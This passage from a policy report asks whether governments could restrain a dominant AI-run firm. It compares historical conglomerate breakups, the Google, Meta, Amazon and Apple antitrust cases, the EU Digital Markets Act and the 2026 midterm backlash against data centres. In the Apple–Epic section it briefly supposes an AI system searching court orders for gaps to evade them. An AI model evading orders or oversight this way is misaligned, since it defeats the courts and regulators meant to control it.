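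The SEC could enforce the Act without proving what anybody intended, which would be very useful against an AI-run firm. It had to find out what a company owned and where its power lines ran, and an outsider can check those facts. A similar law could, for example, bar any firm from owning both data centres and drug companies, and officials could enforce it without understanding the AI system.

### Israel's concentration law

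Israel's large business groups were much younger than America's had been. Many dated from the 1990s, when the government sold state companies to a few heavily indebted investors, whom Israelis called tycoons. By 2010, 24 groups controlled 136 of the 596 companies on the Tel Aviv stock exchange and about 68% of the exchange's total value, according to *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law* (Botosh, 2020), a review for Israel's parliament, the Knesset. One group was a pyramid with seven layers of companies, each controlling the layer below.

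The tycoons were popular in the early 2000s. They lost their reputation for brilliance in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when their overseas property investments fell sharply in value. Ordinary Israelis also discovered that their pension funds had bought a lot of the groups' bonds. Some of the largest groups asked the government for a bailout, and it refused.

The Bank of Israel had warned that the groups might endanger the financial system, and in October 2010 the government appointed a committee to look into them. The following summer, hundreds of thousands of people protested against the cost of housing and basic goods, according to Ynetnews' *Israel passes law to break up big conglomerates*. Many blamed the groups, with some reason, since the largest, IDB, controlled both the mobile phone company Cellcom and the supermarket chain Shufersal.

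The protests may have made the process more ambitious, although they did not start it. In its interim report in October 2011, the committee mainly proposed stronger rights for small shareholders, which would have left the pyramids in place. In its final report in 2012, it recommended limits on the pyramids themselves. The Knesset passed the resulting law in December 2013 with no votes against it, even though the groups had bought newspapers and television channels in the previous decade, apparently to influence public opinion.

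The law had three main parts:

- **Layers.** New pyramids could have no more than two layers of public companies. Existing ones had to come down to three layers by December 2017 and two by December 2019. The limit also covered private companies with publicly traded bonds.
- **Finance and industry.** No group could control both a financial company with more than 40 billion shekels in assets (about $11 billion) and a non-financial business with more than 6 billion shekels in annual sales or in debt.
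- **State assets.** Before awarding a licence for essential infrastructure, such as a power plant or a port, officials had to consider how much of the whole economy the bidder already controlled.

The second part forced the Delek Group to choose between its insurance company, Phoenix, and its energy business (VCPost, *Israel passes law to break up big conglomerates*, 2013). Private equity funds eventually bought Phoenix. Eight groups in the same position had sold one business or the other by the end of 2019.

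The third part is unusual because it required Israeli officials to consider a group's total presence across markets. Antitrust law normally treats each market separately, so it does little about a firm with a modest share of fifty markets. In 2019 the officials listed 75 groups as "concentrated" and therefore subject to this check. An AI that could run any business competently might well spread across many industries without dominating any of them, and this is the only law among these cases that would take that into account.

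The groups shrank a great deal while the law was coming into force:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Business groups | 34 (2008) | 13 (2019) |
| Listed companies belonging to groups | 114 (2012) | 72 (2019) |
| Groups' share of stock market value | Over 70% (2010) | About 30% (2019) |
| Companies in the third to fifth layers of pyramids | 67 (2010) | 13 (September 2017) |
| Share of bank credit going to the 20 largest borrowing groups | 54.6% (2008) | 30.4% (2017) |

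The first three rows come from Hamdani and his colleagues, the fourth from a securities regulator's study that XBMA cites, and the last from Botosh.

The law caused less of the decline than the table suggests. The decline began before 2013, and several groups were collapsing under their debts anyway. The law directly affected 37 listed companies. In 21 cases the group removed a layer by buying out the small shareholders or merging two of its own companies, so the same family kept control of the same businesses. Most sales to outsiders happened because a group could not pay its creditors. Of 29 companies that reported a change in ownership structure to the stock exchange, 14 gave the law as the reason. But as part of the same policy, the authorities had also told banks to lend less to the groups, which made it harder for the weak ones to survive.

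The law may not have brought the lower prices that protesters wanted. Globes' *Knesset passes Concentration Law* (2013) reports that Nissan Slomiansky, who steered the bill through the Knesset, promised it would lower prices. Frohm, writing for the OECD, still describes the cost of living as a key challenge in Israel that leads to frequent protests. A supermarket chain can charge just as much after its owner sells an insurance company. This does not prove that the law failed, since prices might have been higher without it.

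The limit on layers would do very little to an AI-run firm. It applies only to companies with outside shareholders or bondholders, because a pyramid depends on outside investors. A firm that paid for its own growth and owned all of its subsidiaries outright could ignore the limit, but the rule separating finance from industry would still apply.

### Japan and South Korea

The other two countries in the comparison are the extreme cases. In Japan, the American occupation set out after 1945 to dissolve the *zaibatsu*, family-controlled groups that owned over a quarter of the country's capital and had equipped its army. Officials seized the families' shares and sold them, mostly to employees and local residents. They also removed the managers and banned holding companies. By 1950 they had transferred shares amounting to more than 40% of Japan's corporate assets.

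The occupation achieved part of its aim, since the families never regained control. But the Americans left the big banks alone, partly because they had begun to worry more about communism than about monopoly. New groups formed as the banks bought shares in their old partner companies, which also bought shares in one another. By the mid-1950s, individuals held no larger a share of the stock market than they had before the war.

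South Korea's big family business groups, the *chaebol*, came out of a severe economic crisis stronger, despite public anger and a reforming president. Many Koreans blamed the financial crash of 1997 on groups such as Samsung and Hyundai, which had expanded on cheap loans. Kim Dae-jung's government, with support from the International Monetary Fund, made the groups publish better accounts, appoint independent directors and reduce their debts. It did not try to break them up. Some large groups went bankrupt, but the survivors flourished. Between 2001 and 2017 the economy grew by about 170% in nominal terms, while Samsung's assets grew by 570%. Seven of the ten largest groups of 2001 were still in the top ten in 2018.

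Hamdani and his colleagues offer two explanations: governance reforms are too weak to reduce economic power, and later presidents lost interest, possibly because of the groups' lobbying. They also acknowledge that some of these companies were simply very good at what they did. They call their conclusions tentative because they studied only four countries, which they did not choose at random.

In Korea, independent directors and better disclosure left the firms as powerful as before. Many people would try these remedies first to restore human oversight of an AI-run firm, and the Korean case suggests they might not reduce its power either.

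### Market investigations in Britain and Germany

British law allows a breakup without a crisis or a special statute. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the competition authorities can investigate an entire market for features that harm competition. If they find one, they can order companies to make changes, including selling parts of their business, even if those companies have broken no law.

The best-known target was BAA, which the government had privatised in 1987 as a single company. It owned seven airports, including Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted, so London's main airports had no reason to compete for airlines. The Office of Fair Trading asked the Competition Commission to investigate in March 2007. Two years later the Commission ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow.

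BAA had already put Gatwick up for sale and sold it for about £1.5 billion in 2009. It fought the rest of the order. A tribunal sided with the company because a member of the Commission's panel had links to a possible buyer, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2010. BAA sold Edinburgh in 2012 and Stansted in early 2013, six years after the investigation began. In 2016 the Commission's successor estimated that the benefits to passengers and airlines would reach about £870 million by 2020, although it was evaluating its predecessor's work.

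Germany adopted a similar power in November 2023, after public anger over fuel prices the previous year. If the Federal Cartel Office finds a serious and lasting malfunction in a market, it can order remedies without proving an infringement. It can break up a dominant company only as a last resort, and the law gives owners some protection against a forced sale at a very low price. The first proceeding under this power concerned price reporting in the wholesale fuel trade, not a breakup. The European Union's Digital Markets Act also places duties on large platforms without proof of abuse, but mostly leaves their ownership unchanged.

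These laws show that a democracy can decide in advance to treat market structure as a problem in itself, so legislators do not need to act in each case. Officials still have to show that the structure harms competition. They might be unable to show this for an AI-run firm with several struggling competitors, even if the firm's total wealth was alarming.

### Ant Group and Alibaba

In late 2020, China's government stopped Ant Group, one of the country's most powerful companies, within days. Ant ran the payment app Alipay and arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans. It kept only around 2% of them on its own books, and banks supplied most of the rest and carried the risk. Ant was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for at least $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history.

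On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai and said that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality. On 2 November, officials from four agencies summoned him. The same day, regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start.

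Other measures followed:

- In December 2020 the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma had also founded and that owned about a third of Ant.
- In April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its domestic revenue for 2019, for making merchants sell only on its platform. Two days later, regulators told Ant to reorganise as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision.
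- In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant. His share of the votes fell from over 50% to about 6%.
- In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan (just under $1 billion). A share buyback that month valued the company at around $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

The fine against Alibaba was an ordinary antitrust penalty for conduct that other countries also prohibit. The halt to Ant's share sale was different because the company had gone through the approval process and the authorities changed the rules at the last moment. Regulators were reasonably concerned about loans whose risk fell on the banks, so the speech was probably not the only cause. Neither company challenged the actions in court, and Alibaba publicly thanked the regulator for its fine.

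The state clearly prevailed here, and quickly, but it also did considerable damage. Alibaba's shares lost about four-fifths of their value in two years, although pandemic lockdowns and tensions with the United States contributed. By 2023 officials were trying to reassure private companies that they were welcome. A government with this power does not need to show that a firm is dangerous before using it, and can use it just as easily against a critic.

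The government's quick success in this case is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The government got its way by summoning Ma to a meeting, which worked because he lived in China, wanted the share sale and had a fortune to lose.

### Parliament and the East India Company

The slowest case is also the one where the company looked most like a state. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company governed much of India and had an army of about 200,000 men. Its trading monopoly was entirely lawful, since the Crown had granted it and Parliament had confirmed it. Parliament took 85 years to remove the company from power, in several steps:

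1. **1773.** The company ran short of cash and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, limited its dividends until it repaid the loan, and created a governor-general and council to oversee its Indian territories.
2. **1784.** A government Board of Control took over supervision of the company's political and military affairs. A stronger bill had failed the year before, after the company campaigned against it and George III turned the House of Lords against it.
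3. **1813.** Parliament ended the monopoly on trade with India but let the company keep the China trade, including tea.
4. **1833.** Parliament took away the China monopoly and told the company to stop trading altogether. In return, shareholders received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year, which Indian taxpayers funded. The company continued to govern India on Britain's behalf.
5. **1858.** After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories and army. The company itself survived on paper until 1874.

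The lobbying that Zingales describes preserved the company's privileges for generations. But each time its charter came up for renewal, usually every twenty years, ministers could demand something in exchange. If the charter had had no expiry date, Parliament would have needed the will to act without a deadline. Modern corporations generally exist indefinitely, so an AI-run firm would face no such regular review unless it depended on a licence that expired.

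Parliament had learned of the East India Company's abuses in Bengal by the early 1770s but left it in charge for another three generations. The delay was terrible for people in India, while the company's shareholders received dividends to the end.

### When governments act

The table compares the cases by four conditions that might explain why governments acted. The times run from the first official step until the main measures had taken effect.

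| Case | Economic crisis | Mass protest | Executive free of courts | Firm needed the state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US utility groups | Yes | No | No | No | 24 years (1928–1952) |
| Israeli groups | Partly | Yes | No | Partly, for credit and licences | 9 years (2010–2019) |
| Japanese *zaibatsu* | Yes, after defeat in war | No | Yes | Yes, under occupation | 5 years (1945–1950) |
| Korean *chaebol* | Yes | No | No | Yes, for loans | No lasting reduction |
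| BAA | No | No | No | No | 6 years (2007–2013) |
| Ant Group | No | No | Yes | Yes, for permission to sell shares | 1 day to halt the sale |
| East India Company | Yes, in 1772 | No | No | Yes, for its charter and loans | 85 years (1773–1858) |

No single condition explains these outcomes. Korea had a worse crisis than Israel but achieved much less, and Britain broke up BAA simply in response to an official report. Mass protest mattered in one case, though the committee there was already at work. An executive that courts could not stop acted much faster than the others, but voters in a democracy would take a great risk by creating one to control a company.

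Firms' dependence on the state seems to have mattered more than the table's yes-or-no entries can show. Ministers had leverage over the East India Company because it needed a loan and a new charter, and over Ant because it needed permission to sell shares. A very profitable AI-run firm might need neither a loan nor outside investors. It would still need land, electricity, imported chips and licences to sell medicines, so officials would have something to withhold. Some current proposals for public stakes in AI companies would add to that leverage. It is unclear whether officials would use it while the firm was still growing.

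The record is discouraging because most of these firms were already in trouble when governments acted against them. The American holding companies were going bankrupt, the Israeli groups could not pay their debts, and the East India Company had run out of money. Ruined investors wanted somebody to blame, and weakened owners had less to spend on lobbying. An AI-run firm that stayed profitable and kept its customers happy would resemble only Ant and BAA, and neither case is very reassuring. The Chinese government, which acted against Ant, is not bound by its courts. BAA was a former state monopoly that regulators already supervised, and its airports could not move abroad.

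The American and Israeli laws are the strongest evidence against the no-response view. Legislators in both countries broke up rich, well-connected groups that had mostly kept within the law, and in the American case they did so over the objections of an industry that had already won two votes in the House of Representatives. Zingales's circle of money and political power can therefore be broken. But it seems to re-form when politicians lose interest, as it did in Korea, so the no-response view is more convincing as a description of ordinary times.

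These cases fit the state-prevails view better. In every case except Korea, the government eventually achieved most of its aims, even against a company with its own army. But people remember these cases because a government acted, and nobody has kept a list of the lawful, dominant firms that no government tried to restrain. The democracies also took between six and 85 years. At the end of that time, all of the firms were still roughly as easy to control as at the beginning, and most had become weaker.

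## The cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple

British officials could make BAA sell airports without accusing it of wrongdoing. American enforcers have no comparable power, so they have had to persuade judges that the big technology companies broke the law. Between October 2020 and March 2024 they brought five monopolisation suits, two against Google and one each against Meta, Amazon and Apple. By September 2026 they had lost all three breakup attempts that had been decided, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and the Amazon and Apple trials had not yet begun. In two of the three decided cases, the judge found that the company had broken the law but refused to break it up.

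### Google search

Hardly anyone disputes that Google first became dominant by making a superior search tool. Even Vaheesan (2026) says so in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, and he works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs against the company. Once dominant, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine on their products, and the Justice Department and 11 states sued over these payments in October 2020. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

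Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that these contracts had unlawfully maintained Google's monopoly. Most people keep the search engine that comes with their phone, and search engines improve by using data on which results people click. A rival shut out of the defaults therefore gets fewer searches, improves more slowly and earns less money to bid for the next contract. Google could pay for the defaults out of the profits they helped it earn.

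The enforcers then asked for many remedies. Mehta ruled on these requests in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 2 September.

| Request | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome, Google's web browser | Refused |
| Sale of the Android phone system if other remedies failed | Refused |
| Ban on paying for default placement | Refused, but Google may not buy exclusivity, and default contracts may last only one year |
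| Sharing search data with rivals | Ordered, with fewer data than the enforcers wanted |
| Supplying search results and search ads to rivals | Ordered, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Screens asking users to choose a search engine | Refused |
| A judgment lasting up to ten years | Six years |

Mehta thought the enforcers had "overreached" on Chrome and Android because Google had not used either to impose the illegal restrictions. He applied the causal-link test from the Microsoft appeal. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a law firm whose counsel had signed a brief urging this approach, he reasoned that the government had not connected Chrome closely enough to the harm it had proved and had not shown that milder remedies would fail.

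Mehta allowed the default payments to continue mainly because some of the companies that receive them might suffer "crippling" losses without them. Vaheesan replies that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage. He is surely right about those three, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, depends on Google for most of its income, and its collapse would leave Chrome with one fewer competitor. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* also quotes Mehta as saying he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition did not recover.

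The data-sharing order covers only some of Google's search data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) lets a qualified rival get the address of every page in Google's search index, the dates Google first saw and last visited it, and its spam score. The rival can also get the user data behind two of Google's ranking models, but not the ranking methods themselves. In the first year, a rival may use Google's results to answer up to 40% of its American queries. This limit then falls over five years, to push rivals to build their own search engines.

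The contract rules took effect on 3 February 2026, but the data sharing was delayed. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* reported that Google did not yet have to hand over any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies counted as competitors. By the autumn, Google was complaining that the enforcers wanted more than the court had ordered (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). On 30 October, Mehta told the parties that the continuing delay worried him (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Six years after the suit, officials were still preparing the data sharing that was supposed to help rivals catch up. Google's duty to share user data ends with the six-year judgment, so each month of preparation reduces the time for which it must share.

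An appeals court could still change all of this. Google wants it to throw out the finding of monopolisation and argues that it won "fair and square". The enforcers want it to ban the default payments. The states say that without a ban, Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, but the court scheduled it for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

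### How competition from AI affected the ruling

Mehta wrote that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial in 2023 had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. By then, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would once have looked up on Google.

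This made some of the remedies broader. The contract rules cover Google's own chatbot, Gemini, so Google cannot use exclusive deals for Gemini as it did for search. AI companies can also apply for the search data. According to *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026), the court's technical committee advised in November 2026 that they could receive Google's results too, provided that Google blocked "grounding", which means feeding search results to an AI model so that it can base its answers on them. AI companies would probably want the results mainly for grounding.

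AI also made Mehta more cautious. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that might displace search engines, and he saw a risk in rearranging an industry that was already changing. He wrote that a court in his position has to "gaze into a crystal ball", and that judges are not especially good at predicting the future.

Goldstein and Salib would approve of this caution, since they expect competition to weaken dominant technology firms without government help. But Mehta was relying on a forecast. He found in the same opinion that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and that no new one had entered. Competition may well erode Google's dominance eventually. If it doesn't, Google will have kept its monopoly through several more years of litigation, and a judge will have to start again with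 a payment ban.

Google has cited the strength of AI companies to argue against remedies at both stages of its case. It told Mehta that competition in AI was so intense that further restrictions on Google would be unfair. It now tells the appeals court that AI companies should not get its data because they are succeeding so well without it. An AI-run firm in a fast-moving industry could make similar arguments, and a judge who had just admitted being unable to predict the industry's future would find them difficult to answer.

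### The ad server and the exchange

The second Google case is about the software that sells advertising space on websites. When somebody opens a news site, the site's ad server selects an advertisement for each space. It requests bids from one or more exchanges, and each exchange holds an auction while the page loads. Google owns the leading ad server for publishers, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX, which charges publishers a 20% fee.

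The Justice Department and eight states sued in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied the two products together. A publisher that wanted live bids from AdX had to use DFP. Publishers could hardly do without those bids, because AdX gave them access to the many advertisers who buy through Google's AdWords, so even a better ad server would have struggled to win them over. Google also used DFP to favour its own exchange:

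- "First Look" gave AdX the chance to buy a space before other exchanges could bid.
- "Last Look" let AdX see the best competing bid before it made its own.
- "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

By the end of the remedies trial, the two sides agreed on most of the behavioural remedies but disagreed about ownership. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code DFP uses to pick the winning advertisement and, if necessary, sell the rest of DFP later. Brinkema refused all three on 2 September 2026, in a 106-page opinion that became public two weeks later. The National Law Review sets out her reasons in detail.

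Brinkema's legal reason was again the causal-link test. Google's position owed a lot to lawful conduct, such as attracting advertisers through its search engine, investing for years and buying companies with regulators' approval. The case for a breakup was stronger here than in search, because Google had unlawfully acquired these monopolies as well as maintained them. Brinkema conceded that this made the question "arguably closer", but still ruled against the government.

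Brinkema also doubted that anybody could carry out the sale. AdX relies on Google systems with more than 100 million lines of code, and moving software of that size has taken other companies five to eight years, whereas Google could put the behavioural remedies into effect within 15 months. The government had not found a suitable buyer. At trial she pointed out that an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review, according to Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup*. Google would also probably not have to sell until it had exhausted its appeals.

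A similar objection saved United Shoe Machinery from a breakup in 1953. But Google chose to combine DFP and AdX in one platform in 2018, and Brinkema found that this had entangled them further. A company that expects an antitrust suit has a reason to integrate its products, and a court would find it hard to tell whether the company did so to prevent a breakup or to make the products work better.

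Finally, the government argued that Google could not be trusted to run the exchange fairly. Brinkema replied that a lack of trust cannot justify a breakup. Courts assume that companies will obey their orders, and Google would face punishment for contempt if it did not. She added that private lawsuits would hang over the company like "swords of Damocles".

Damages claims are a real but small threat to Google. On 30 September a New York judge allowed publishers to seek more than $3.2 billion from the company over its ad-tech monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *Google faces US$3.2 billion damage claims on ad-tech monopoly*. Antitrust law triples such damages, so Google might have to pay nearly $10 billion if it lost on every claim. That would be roughly a quarter of 1% of the value of its parent company, Alphabet, which is worth over $4.1 trillion.

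Brinkema ordered Google to do the following for six years, worldwide:

- stop making publishers use DFP in order to get AdX, and end First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules for the sales she covered
- send live AdX bids to rival ad servers on the terms that DFP gets
- connect both products to Prebid, an open-source auction tool that many publishers already use
- let publishers take their data with them when they change ad servers
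- keep a record, for each advertisement, of the competing prices and the reason the winner won
- admit a monitor with access to its documents, employees and source code

The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief" and noted that Google must also stop AdWords from favouring its own tools when it bids. The remedies may lower prices somewhat. The government's expert estimated that ending the Unified Pricing Rules would by itself cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%, in line with its rivals, which would leave the publisher an extra $34 on $1,000 of advertising.

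None of the order was in force by the end of November 2026. It takes effect 60 days after Brinkema enters a final judgment, and on 2 October the two sides were still disputing the timetable and who would monitor Google (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*). The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that Google has said it will appeal against the finding on its publisher tools. In September the Justice Department was still considering its options.

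The European Commission has reached the opposite conclusion about the same business. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own exchange, and it says that only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Under EU law, which applies a different test from American law, the Commission may order a sale if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, and it does not have to show how much of Google's position came from the abuse.

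### Why the case against Meta failed

The government's case against Meta, which owns Facebook, never reached the remedy stage. The FTC sued in December 2020 to undo Facebook's acquisitions of the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. It had reviewed both at the time and let them through. It argued that Facebook had bought two young companies that might have grown into serious competitors. Its evidence included a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

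To prove monopolisation, the FTC first had to show that Meta had monopoly power in some market. It proposed "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family. Meta's only sizeable American competitor in this market was Snapchat. Judge James Boasberg rejected the definition on 18 November 2025. He found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at posts from friends. They mostly watched videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm, as they did on TikTok and YouTube. When people lost access to one of these apps, through an outage or a ban, many moved to the others. Once Boasberg counted TikTok as a competitor, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly, even if YouTube was left out.

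He also held that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling. The statute the FTC relied on lets a court stop only a violation that is happening or about to happen, so it did not matter whether Meta had been a monopolist in 2015.

This is quite good evidence for the markets-first view, since TikTok grew into a serious competitor without help from a court. But the FTC did not sue until eight years after Meta bought Instagram, and the judgment came five years after that. By then, any power Meta had gained from the purchase might already have stopped competitors from getting started. Boasberg's reasoning would help a firm that was dominant for a few years, used that time to become rich, and then moved into other industries, though not one whose dominance kept growing during the case, as an AI-run firm's might.

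The FTC has appealed, and the court will hear the appeal in January 2027, the same month as Google's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is among those urging the court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

### Amazon and Apple

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They accuse it of punishing sellers who offer lower prices on other websites, and of pressing sellers to pay for its warehouses and delivery so that their goods qualify for Prime, its subscription service. Amazon says that its rules keep prices low for shoppers. In September 2026 the case had not yet come to trial. The FTC had just accused Amazon in a separate suit of secretly inflating prices in its advertising auctions, as Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case* mentions, but that suit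 alleges unfair and deceptive practices rather than antitrust violations.

The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024. It alleges that Apple makes it hard for customers to switch from the iPhone to another phone by limiting what other companies' smartwatches, digital wallets and messaging apps can do on an iPhone. Apple replies that its control over the iPhone protects privacy and security. A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, and it is also waiting for trial.

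Both cases involve companies that grew mostly by building popular products, so they may be more informative about an AI-run firm than the Meta case. States are also gaining a way to act without federal law. California has passed its own ban on monopolisation, which enforcers can use from 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### The Digital Markets Act

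European legislators wanted rules that would apply to the largest platforms without a trial like any of these. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company is presumptively a "gatekeeper" if it meets three conditions:

1. It had at least €7.5 billion in annual European sales in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and it runs the same platform service in at least three member states.
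2. The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
3. It reached those numbers of users in each of the last three years.

The European Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as gatekeepers in September 2023, and added the hotel-booking company Booking the following year. The first six had to comply from March 2024. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own services above competitors' in search results, and it must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. To enforce these rules, the Commission does not have to define a market, prove a monopoly or show that anybody suffered harm.

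This saved a lot of time at the start. Google had a duty to share search data with competitors in Europe five months before Mehta ruled that it was a monopolist in the United States. But the general duty was not enough, and in January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and with whom. Legislators can avoid a trial, but the regulator still has to settle the technical details with a company that knows its own systems far better.

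The Commission issued its first fines under the Act in April 2025, fining Apple €500 million for restricting app developers and Meta €200 million over how it got users' consent to combine their personal data. The maximum is 10% of worldwide annual sales, or 20% for repeated offences. Apple's fine was about 0.15% of its sales. If a gatekeeper breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can also order it to sell businesses.

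Some evidence suggests the Act has changed what people do. Apple and Google had to show many European phone users a list of browsers, and several small browser companies then reported large jumps in new users. Apple also had to allow other companies' app stores on the iPhone. But those early reports came from companies that had gains to report, and Google kept about 90% of European searches in the Act's first year. Apple has also held back some new features in Europe and blamed the Act, which hurts its customers there whether or not the explanation is fair.

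The Act's duties depend on a firm's size, so it avoids the main difficulty in using American law against an AI-run firm that had done nothing wrong. But it covers only listed types of service, such as search engines, app stores, social networks and virtual assistants. A firm that used AI to design medicines or run factories could grow very large without becoming a gatekeeper.

### Should the judges have gone further?

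Supporters of the Google rulings think a remedy should only undo the effects of the violation. The National Law Review's commentary says that the bar for breakups is high "as it should be", and that courts should fix the unlawful conduct and supervise compliance. On this view, taking away a business that Google mostly built or bought lawfully would punish it for succeeding. Crandall's evidence from the telephone industry partly supports their position, since Canada opened long-distance calling to competition with an access rule and no breakup.

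Vaheesan thinks both judges recognised Google's wrongdoing and then let it keep the tools it had used. He cites a 1961 Supreme Court decision that called divestiture the "most effective" antitrust remedy and refused to rule it out because of hardship to the defendant. But in that case du Pont had to give up its shares in General Motors, which is much easier than separating two pieces of software. His argument about the default payments is stronger. Google can go on paying Apple billions of dollars a year with money it earned partly by breaking the law, and Mehta could have stopped this without ordering a breakup.

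Critics can also point to Alphabet's shares, which rose by more than 8% the day after Mehta's ruling, according to SiliconANGLE's *In major antitrust ruling, Google gets to keep Chrome and Android* (2025). Investors were clearly relieved, but the rise does not measure how much monopoly power Google kept. If they had seen a 40% chance of a harsh ruling that would cut Alphabet's value by 20%, the shares would have traded 8% below their value without that risk, and removing it would have raised them by nearly 9%. An 80% chance of a 10% loss would have produced the same rise. Part of the feared loss would also have come from selling Chrome in a hurry at a poor price, not from losing monopoly profit.

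Mehta and Brinkema may have been right that the law did not justify a breakup, and Vaheesan may also be right that Google will remain dominant. Vaheesan's point matters more to someone worried about an AI-run firm, because the causal-link test could leave such a firm dominant too.

The remedies the judges did order depend on Google's obedience, but both judges refused the enforcers' request for clauses forbidding Google to circumvent the orders, calling them too vague. Apple's response to a 2021 order shows the risk. In a private case brought by the games company Epic, a judge told Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged up to 27% on the purchases and restricted how developers could display them. The judge held it in contempt in April 2025. On 11 January 2027 the Supreme Court will consider whether a company can be in contempt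 for violating the "spirit" of an order that did not expressly ban what it did, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*. If Apple wins, judges will have to foresee each evasion and expressly prohibit it, and an AI system looking for gaps in an order might find more of them than Apple's lawyers did.

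## Public anger at AI companies and what it has produced

When judges decline to break up a dominant company, anyone who still wants to restrain it has to persuade legislators, who worry about voters. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, American voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, elected several candidates who had campaigned against the AI industry, and approved almost every proposed local limit on data centres, the warehouses full of computers that AI systems run on. The AI industry's political spending did not prevent these results. But by late November, the election had produced few rules that AI companies had to obey.

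### What voters were angry about

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

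Communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures concerning data centres. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

The measures varied in strength. In Ohio, which held 21 of the votes, Piqua and Urbana banned data centres outright, while Defiance and Conneaut banned only those using more than 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). One Kansas measure banned the data centres that use the most water for ten years (The New Republic, 2026, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*). Other measures last only 180 days or are only advisory. State law also protects many projects that already have approval.

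These limits may help companies that built early. The National Law Review tells investors that existing data centres may earn higher rents because the new rules make it harder for competitors to build. An AI-run firm that already owned its data centres would benefit in the same way.

Statewide results may matter more. About a quarter of the American data centre capacity due to open by 2030 is in Texas. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had predicted that the state would become the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a construction moratorium. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

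The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, thinks AI was not a defining issue for many voters in the election the Democrats won. It cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, AI and data centres ranked tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. The institute also points out that just over half of the successful ballot measures came from Ohio.

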